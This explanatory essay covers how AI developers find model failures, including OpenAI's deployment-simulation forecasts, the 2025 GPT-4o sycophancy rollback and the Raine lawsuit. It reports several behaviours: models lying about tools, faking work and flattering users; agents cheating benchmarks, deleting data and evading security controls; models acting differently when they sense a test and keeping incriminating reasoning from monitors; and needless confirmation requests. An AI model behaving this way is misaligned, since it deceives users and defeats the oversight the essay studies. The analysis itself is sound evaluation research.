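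Asking for the number won't identify someone who has a wrong answer ready. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel studied such people in a laboratory in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), the work on base rates that Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite.

Participants had to judge how likely a project was to succeed after a positive test. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes, and the test was right 80% of the time. It would be positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so the correct answer was 12 out of 29, or 41%. More than half of the participants who had the success rate and the test's accuracy answered 80%. They ignored how rare success was, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

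The main experiment had 128 students, half of whom received the 15% and 80% figures. All of them then went through 200 rounds, seeing a test result and the true outcome each time, with a record of every past round on the screen. They should have seen about 59 positive tests, of which about 24 were successes. Someone who believed that 80% of positive tests were successes should have expected 47.

The researchers ran further versions with other participants. In one, they told people after the first round if their answers were wrong. In two others, they replaced the list of past rounds with a running table, which included the share of positive tests that had turned out to be successes.

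| What participants had | Average answer after 200 rounds (correct answer 41%) |
| --- | --- |
| The figures and raw feedback | 54% |
| Raw feedback only | 46% |
| The figures, raw feedback and a message that the first answer was wrong | 43% |
| The figures and a running summary | 44% |
| A running summary only | 41% |

The group with the figures had started at an average of 64%, so they did learn something from the feedback. But they ended further from the truth than people who had started with less information. The message worked about as well as the summary, even though it contained no new data about the projects.

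Confidence seems to have made people stop looking at the feedback. When Esponda and colleagues let participants fix their answers for all the remaining rounds, half of those with the figures did so within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those without them. Only 4% of those with the figures followed the feedback for all 200 rounds, compared with 31% of those without.

These participants knew which number they had to estimate, whereas the farmers had never thought the number worth knowing. A summary helped both groups, but a developer that is sure of its January test result may also need someone to tell it plainly that the result no longer holds.

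People who correct their answer to one problem may still get the next one wrong. After the main experiment, when almost all the students had seen a summary and reached roughly the right answer, they were given a new problem with a success rate of 95% and a test that was right 85% of the time. This time everyone received the figures. Base-rate neglect was less common among those who had worked with figures before (25%) than among those who hadn't (47%). But even the first group, when told that a test was negative, put the chance of success at 41% on average, when the right answer was 77%. A developer that has corrected its estimate for one model could likewise make the same mistake with the next.

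### What carries over to AI companies

Unlike the farmers, AI companies employ analysts, but having professional managers doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the right records. Hanna and colleagues cite an experiment by Bloom and others (2013) in which Indian textile plants received free consulting. Some of the advice was as simple as recording defects for each design, and productivity rose by 17%. The consultants also helped put their advice into practice, so a summary of the records can't explain the whole gain.

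Companies can also automate much of the summarising. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations by features such as topic and has a model title each group, so that analysts can find patterns they weren't looking for. The paper reports that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The tool helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which analysts couldn't have spotted from any one conversation. The tool's output is much closer to the farmers' summary table than to their raw results. But somebody still decides which features the tool extracts and which to compare with failures. Sorting conversations by topic wouldn't necessarily reveal that the long ones go wrong.

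Automated reviewers can also miss what nobody has asked them to find. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which a coding agent on a benchmark had searched a project's version history, where it could find and copy the correct answer. The model called this a routine step and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the trick. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found something similar with written radiology cases. Asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% of cases, although it almost always did so when asked for all significant findings. The effect varied widely across the seven models tested. A separate reviewer with open-ended instructions caught every omission in a small test of 24 scenarios, so a company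 can reduce the problem by adding an open-ended review.

Zhong and colleagues offer another way to search without first choosing what to look for. Their tool compares the actions of different models, or of one model on different tasks, and directs a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. In tests on coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, a reviewer following the tool's order would reach the first clear case at about the fourth action, compared with the 91st when sampling at random. The tool also led the researchers to a previously unknown loophole in a different benchmark. When the benchmark's maintainers closed it, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Because the method relies on differences between groups, it would probably miss a bad behaviour that all the groups shared.

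Developers also have many users. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), companies usually discover the full range of a model's failures only after release, through the variety of people who use it. But users mostly look at their own conversations, and people easily misjudge how carefully others are looking. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), about half of the participants failed to infer that peers with stronger incentives to pay attention would be more accurate. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that answers are fine because users with little reason to check them have not complained.

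The number of variables counts against AI companies. Hanna and colleagues suppose that each of N variables matters with probability p, and that a person expects a given variable to matter with probability q. The chance that she starts out dismissing at least one variable that matters is

1 − [pq + (1 − p)]^N

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.9, this comes to about 18% for 10 variables and 87% for 100. A chatbot's behaviour may depend on the language, the length of the conversation, the user's purpose, the tools and many other things, and on combinations of these. A computer can check all the combinations. But 50 variables make 1,225 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 61 of those would look important by chance, so someone has to decide which ones to pursue.

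The farmers also had a stable technology, while a developer may replace its model within months. Replacement lets analysts compare the old model with the new one, but leaves less time to collect evidence about each. Suppose that long conversations make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic and fail 2% of the time, while short ones fail 1% of the time. Over three months, the boiler manufacturer, with 1,000 conversations a month, would see about three failures in long conversations, when it would expect one or two if length didn't matter. That is too small a difference to reveal the pattern before the next update. A developer with a million conversations a day would see about 1,000 such failures a day instead of 500, and could find the pattern in a day if someone split the failures by length.

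## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, checked after release

A finding about one model, such as that it fails more often in long conversations, may not apply to the model that replaces it. The easiest guess is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has compared this guess with forecasts from a more laborious method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real messages that people sent to an older one.

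The boiler manufacturer could use this method too. It would take a random sample of June's conversations, delete the assistant's last answer in each, and have the new version write another, instead of asking the 200 questions from January again. The installers' error codes would turn up in the sample even if nobody at the company had thought to ask about them.

### How deployment simulation works

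1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent use of the current model. They keep everything that came before each message and remove everything after it.

2. Have the new model write the next reply. It writes only one, because simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

3. Search for new misbehaviour. An automated audit goes through the replies looking for problems that aren't yet on the researchers' list.

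4. Freeze the forecasts. The researchers add any important new problem to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each item, and count. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast for harassment is 20 per 100,000.

5. Run the same measurement after release. The same graders label the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecasts.

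A written forecast of 20 per 100,000 is easier to prove wrong than a vague expectation that the new model will be about as safe as the old one, provided that somebody checks the forecast after release.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The main test is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The researchers forecast its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and checked the forecasts against about 700,000 conversations. Eleven of the 20 are kinds of content that the model shouldn't produce, such as harassment. The rest mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing web search results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

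To measure how far off a forecast was, the researchers mostly use the multiplicative error:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ observed) and (observed ÷ forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2. Subtracting one rate from the other would make the forecast of 20 look twice as bad as the forecast of 5, and would make almost any error in forecasting a rare behaviour look trivial.

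### Testing the belief that nothing has changed

The previous-rate baseline is the forecast that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the one before it. This could be an outdated assumption, because OpenAI's figures were well founded on measurements of GPT-5.2 but described a model it was about to replace. OpenAI needed to forecast GPT-5.4's rate in each category.

The table gives eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

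| Behaviour | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation's forecast | Observed rate (GPT-5.4) | Closer forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Previous rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |
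| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Previous rate |
| Claiming to have finished the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Previous rate |

Over all 20 categories, the simulation was closer in 11 and the previous rate in nine. That is barely better than a coin toss, and on the score the researchers had committed to in advance, the simulation did slightly worse. For each category this score is

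−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number that showed the behaviour. It measures how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower is better. The researchers averaged it over the categories and found no sign that the simulation was better (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would favour the simulation at least this much about two times in three.

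This score gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21 and fabricated facts by a factor of only 2.5, but the second error worsened its score nearly twice as much because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have scored better than the old rates. Twenty categories from one release are therefore too few to establish which is the better forecast.

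Some of the study's more impressive figures also don't show whether the simulation forecasts better than the previous rate does. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the simulation's forecasts correlated strongly with the observed rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of 1.5 across the releases, but repeating the old rates also gives about 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

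### Why a belief that is usually right is hard to dislodge

The simulation did much better in the categories where the rate of misbehaviour had changed most. GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of them. It was closer in only three of the other nine.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. When a rate changes by a factor of less than 1.5, using the previous rate as the forecast gives an error of less than 1.5, so any other method has to be very precise to beat it. Williams and colleagues also found that their simulation was biased, which distorted its forecasts most where the true rate had barely changed. For example, the rate of concealing uncertainty went from 244 to 247, while the simulation forecast 339. A team that believed the simulation would have looked for the cause of a 39% rise that hadn't happened.

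A developer also can't choose to trust the simulation only where rates have changed, because it learns which rates have changed only after release. In eight categories, the simulation forecast that the rate would differ from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In four of them, the rate changed by at least that much in the forecast direction. In one, it moved in the forecast direction but by less. In the other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation forecast a fall and the rate rose. Those three give someone who prefers the old figures a reasonable case.

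This obstacle differs from the inattention that keeps errors stable in the theory of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, since the OpenAI team was measuring the relevant quantity. The old belief is a good forecast most of the time. If a rate stays the same in nine releases out of ten, a team that checks every release will confirm the old figure nine times, and after the fifth or sixth its manager may well question the need for checks. The tenth release can still bring an important change. Lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A forecast based on the previous rate would have missed that increase, while the simulation predicted it almost exactly.

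### Forecasting the direction of change

Often a developer mainly wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The previous-rate baseline can't predict this, so the researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, which use real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails more of these tests than the old one did, they predict that the problem will get worse.

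For changes of at least 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). All 13 cases concern disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts don't cover the other categories. The same few categories also recur from release to release. Only four cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two.

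Three of the six wrong forecasts from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests showed a tie each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. In production, extremist content rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts was right on 7 of 10 forecasts, and the other method on 9 of 10. Ignoring the ties altogether would still be unfair, because a test that every model passes gives no warning.

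The simulation correctly predicted error trends in 20 of the 27 comparisons (74%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 16 (59%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the simulation's accuracy as 92% in its key points, but that figure covers only the large changes.

### Calculator hacking

The simulation's worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

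GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. In 700,000 replies, that is about 250 cases instead of the forecast 12. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given a figure too low by a factor of 3.2. The simulation's figure was too low by a factor of 21, an error that only measurement after release revealed.

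Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. When the researchers retrospectively audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour even though it wasn't in the conversations they had started from. OpenAI could therefore have found it before release. Such a search might help with the errors that are hardest to correct according to the theory of limited attention, those about possibilities nobody has thought of. But this is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

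For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. The threshold comes from the sample size of 700,000 replies, in which a behaviour that common would appear about 20 times, and almost certainly at least ten. The researchers assume that their audit would detect anything that appears ten times. If it wouldn't, a new behaviour could be well above the threshold and go undetected.

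### Where the errors came from

A forecast made from old conversations can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one, for example when a tool works differently. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's.

Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, 12 of 100,000 simulated replies to its own conversations, and 30 of 100,000 real replies. The first two rates differ only in the conversations used, which account for a factor of 1.2. The second and third differ only in the setting, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. The forecast is therefore too low by a factor of 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. One factor can also raise the rate while the other lowers it, so an accurate forecast may contain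 two errors that cancel out.

The imperfect copy of the real setting caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one about calculator hacking. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They report that they have since fixed this.

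This is encouraging, since a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. It is also a warning about routine evaluation, because the developer had the right model and the right questions and still got a rate that was wrong by a factor of 21. The researchers also caution that successive GPT-5 models were fairly similar to use. If a new model could do something its predecessors couldn't, people might start to ask for things that don't appear in the old conversations.

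### Rates that moved between releases

The researchers also tracked the rates week by week while a single model was in use, excluding GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than it changed between one model and the next. Among the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger.

The previous rate is therefore less definite than it seems. GPT-5.2's figure for harassment is an average over several weeks, and the rate may have been quite different in the last week than in the first. A developer that tests only at each release would miss much of this change.

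Some of the variation may have come from adjustments OpenAI made while the models were in use, including changes to their system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). The data don't show how much of the variation was due to these adjustments and how much to users. Either way, the researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

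### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is another reason to start from real conversations. To measure it, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work without saying where they came from, and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. The tests included coding tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

| Source of the record | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
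| --- | --- |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |

The model seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes about real conversations involved people trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, or act on that thought, so the researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned that it was being evaluated in 27% of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations. A second model judged that such thoughts often influenced what GPT-5.2 did in the tests. OpenAI has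 acknowledged elsewhere that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters a great deal when a developer is checking a belief such as "the model doesn't deceive users". If the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nearly all of them, the developer can repeat the test at every release and get the same reassuring result each time, even if the model deceives users after release. Recognition may not matter much for a competition maths problem, since the model still has to solve it.

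### What the check couldn't cover

The graders are also models, and they make mistakes. The same graders label the simulated and the real replies, so some mistakes cancel out when the researchers compare the two. If a grader catches only half of all harassment, the forecast and the observed rate might both be 20 when the true rate is 40. The forecast would look perfect, but the developer would still believe that harassment was half as common as it is.

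The study also leaves out a lot of traffic. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it omits temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and other firms' products that use the models. The models may well behave differently in these settings, for example when someone turns on a temporary chat to discuss something sensitive.

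OpenAI says these experiments could not forecast behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happened once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million, however realistic.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, at about the time of the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the measurement period had ended. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. That protects against fitting the forecasts to the results, but a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first set. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision.

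| Stage of the analysis | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First forecasts, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections to the analysis | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a copying mistake in the registered figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, which was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake made the old rate look like a poor forecast, and fixing it accounts for nearly all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. Another correction strengthened the Challenging Prompts baseline. Because of this timing, the researchers don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation.

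The researchers published both corrections even though they counted against OpenAI's method, which is a good reason to trust the paper. But OpenAI built the model, chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and marked the forecasts, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the private conversations. They can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older versions of ChatGPT. When the researchers tried this, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat could give outsiders a rough check on a developer's claims.

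### What happened to later forecasts

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind in several system cards, the safety testing reports it issues with new models. The first appeared as a pilot in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The company used them mainly to look for signs of deterioration and concluded that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. Whether that was correct depends on what counts as very significant. Calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled, and extremist content rose about fivefold but still appeared in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 replies.

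The revised forecasts weren't better in every category. In March, OpenAI forecast that about 47 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The April revision lowered this to 36.5, but the observed rate was 63.4.

The researchers first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes on 21 April, and GPT-5.5 followed two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains new forecasts and warns that the method was still experimental and sometimes had "significant biases". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that OpenAI had since changed its simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. Improving the method had therefore prevented anyone from properly checking how well the previous version worked. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. It might have avoided the problem by keeping a copy of the old graders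 and running them once more on the new traffic.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts reflect what the company had learned. OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's real rates, so that any bias the two simulations share cancels out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 produced, about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health, and no calculator hacking. It tested each category at a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of tests, so one or two of the changes it picked out may be noise.

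OpenAI's forecasts of fabricated facts show how hard it can be to act on a surprising result. When a simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate more facts, OpenAI suspected that the step which removes personal details from conversations was producing false alarms. When a later simulation suggested an increase for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company said that the rate was very low and that the grader for this category was known to be less precise. Both explanations may be correct. But the result of the preregistered comparison depended on this category, and GPT-5.4's observed rate in it was two and a half times the forecast. If the grader is that unreliable, OpenAI has little basis for believing that its models seldom fabricate facts, or for any other estimate of the rate.

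OpenAI also simulates how its own employees use new models as coding agents. This is harder because an agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and outside services, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A second model, with access to a copy of the original files, therefore makes up plausible responses to the agent's commands. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without permission or getting around security controls. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it saw increases of similar size, though it describes this match in a single sentence.

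OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts less serious misbehaviour from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

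Leaving those tasks out deals only with awareness that the model writes down. The monitor relies largely on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor had less evidence to work from. But Astra also did better in tests based on the models' actions. In one, Sol attacked a planted target outside its assigned task in 55% of attempts, while Astra never did. So at least part of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell how much.

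## ChatGPT in 2025: flattery and long conversations

OpenAI's researchers could forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools because they had already decided to count such lies. About a year earlier, the company had released an update to ChatGPT, but none of its launch tests measured the update's worst fault, flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT had used since May 2024, on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes faults beyond flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing their negative emotions.

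The rollout finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the launch tests measured

OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before the release. Fixed tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. An A/B test gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly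 off.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

So the theory of channeled attention doesn't quite fit, since people at OpenAI had this possibility in mind. But the company had no measurement of it when deciding whether to launch. The managers weighed good test results and happy users against the vague unease of a few testers, some of whom were more worried about the model's tone and style. They launched, which OpenAI has since called "the wrong call". Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that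 turned out fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention this.

The second of the five steps from event to correction was the first to fail. OpenAI presumably had the replies from the A/B test, but nobody counted the sycophantic ones. The testers noticed a mismatch that they couldn't name, so they came close to the third step without a measurement.

### How approval can rise with the fault

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and adjusting the model to produce more replies like those that score well. The April update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

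People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so approval can rise as the advice gets worse. In a hypothetical example, two versions of a chatbot have 1,000 users each. In each group, 900 people ask ordinary questions, and 80% of them approve of the answer. The other 100 describe a bad plan, and 90% of them approve if the chatbot endorses the plan, but only 50% approve if it objects.

| | Old version | New version |
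| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad plans it endorses, out of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| People with bad plans who approve | 54 | 82 |
| Other people who approve | 720 | 720 |
| Overall approval | 77.4% | 80.2% |

The new version endorses eight times as many bad plans, and its approval rises by almost three percentage points.

A bigger A/B test would make the developer more confident in the worse chatbot. A rise of this size could easily be chance with 1,000 people per version, but would almost certainly be real with 10,000. In the invented case of the 158 failures, the total at least didn't support the wrong belief more than the right one. Here the number moves in the direction everyone hopes for, so it gives nobody a reason to look further. The developer needs to measure the share of bad plans that the chatbot endorses, which requires someone other than the user to judge the plans.

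OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the update and as one of the measures in the A/B test that informed the decision to release it. A model that has learned to win users' approval can be expected to do well on such a measure.

The timing of ratings also matters, because someone who gets an enthusiastic reply about quitting a job rates it within seconds, long before finding out whether quitting was a good idea. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

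It was more reasonable to assume that users' approval was a good guide to quality when people mostly used ChatGPT for things they could check, such as code they could run. By 2025 many were asking for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI wrote it hadn't seen as much even a year before. This change in use, together with a change in how OpenAI trained the model, made the assumption outdated.

### Whether sycophancy became a routine measurement

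Monitoring after release worked quickly, and OpenAI made its first fix three days after the rollout began. User feedback seems to have misled staff before the launch, but afterwards it was among the signals that alerted them to the problem. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that after the launch, a few hundred million people could complain in their own words about things that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't capture.

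OpenAI rolled the update back and promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the A/B test results looked good.

Three months later, OpenAI published measurements of sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, a measurement it had lacked in April. Sycophancy was 69% less frequent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less frequent among paying users.

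OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to reward GPT-5 in training and to test it. If the same grader produced both sets of scores, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader recognises as sycophancy, rather than sycophancy in general. Sampling real conversations doesn't rule this out. People who hadn't seen the grader's instructions could check the grader by labelling some of the replies themselves.

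It's unclear how regularly OpenAI has measured sycophancy since then. Its October 2025 update to the card gives scores in 13 categories of disallowed content, and sycophancy isn't among them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for its 2026 models, so the August 2025 scores describe models that it has replaced several times. The closest later measurement is from Williams and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance more than GPT-5.2 did, but a chatbot can encourage someone to depend on it without flattering them.

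### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on

Another assumption was that if ChatGPT responds properly when someone first mentions suicide, it will still do so 200 messages later. OpenAI never published this assumption, but tests that end after one question and answer depend on it.

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time, it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

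OpenAI also said that a separate safeguard, the classifiers meant to block harmful replies, had let some through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned about long conversations "over time", without giving a date or a failure rate. Knowing the date would help identify what went wrong. If OpenAI had known for many months, it had completed the first four steps and was slow to take the fifth, changing its practice. If it found out in the summer of 2025, the failure was probably at the second step, because nobody had measured how the safeguards performed late in a conversation.

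### What the Raine family alleges

On the day OpenAI published that statement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems recorded his decline as it happened, flagging 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that OpenAI nevertheless never stopped a conversation, and that its moderation tool rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph he uploaded at 0%.

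If these allegations are true, the first step succeeded and the third failed, because the scores existed but were not seen by anyone whose job was to act on them. OpenAI's August statement is at least consistent with that. It describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, but for self-harm it mentions only supportive replies, hotlines and automatic blocking, with no human review. There are reasons for such a choice, and OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

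Flags of this kind alone would also not have refuted the assumption about long conversations. They mostly measure how much distress a user expresses, but the assumption was about how the model replies, and it could have replied well to every flagged message. OpenAI could, however, have used the flags to choose which conversations to read, then tested the assumption directly by comparing a sample of earlier and later replies from them.

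The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. They point out that in the GPT-5 System Card the model has a perfect score for self-harm instructions on one set of tests and a much lower one on a newer set with longer conversations. The card confirms that the newer set, unlike the old one, consists largely of conversations with many turns. Recent models had scored so close to perfect on the old set that OpenAI could no longer learn much from the results. However, OpenAI also made the newer set harder on purpose, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from length and how much from difficulty. Separating the two would require giving the model the same difficult request at the start of a conversation and again after many messages.

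OpenAI disputes the case. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company argued that the family had quoted selectively from chats that need more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Its court filing denied that ChatGPT caused the death and noted that the teenager had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had misused the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. But OpenAI had been training its models to handle such conversations since early 2023, so it expected people to have them.

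According to the same filing, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That figure is relevant to blame, but it isn't enough to determine whether the safeguards held. In OpenAI's own example from August, the model recommends a hotline early in the conversation but gives a harmful answer later, a failure that counting referrals would not detect.

A California court has since combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

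### The figures from October 2025

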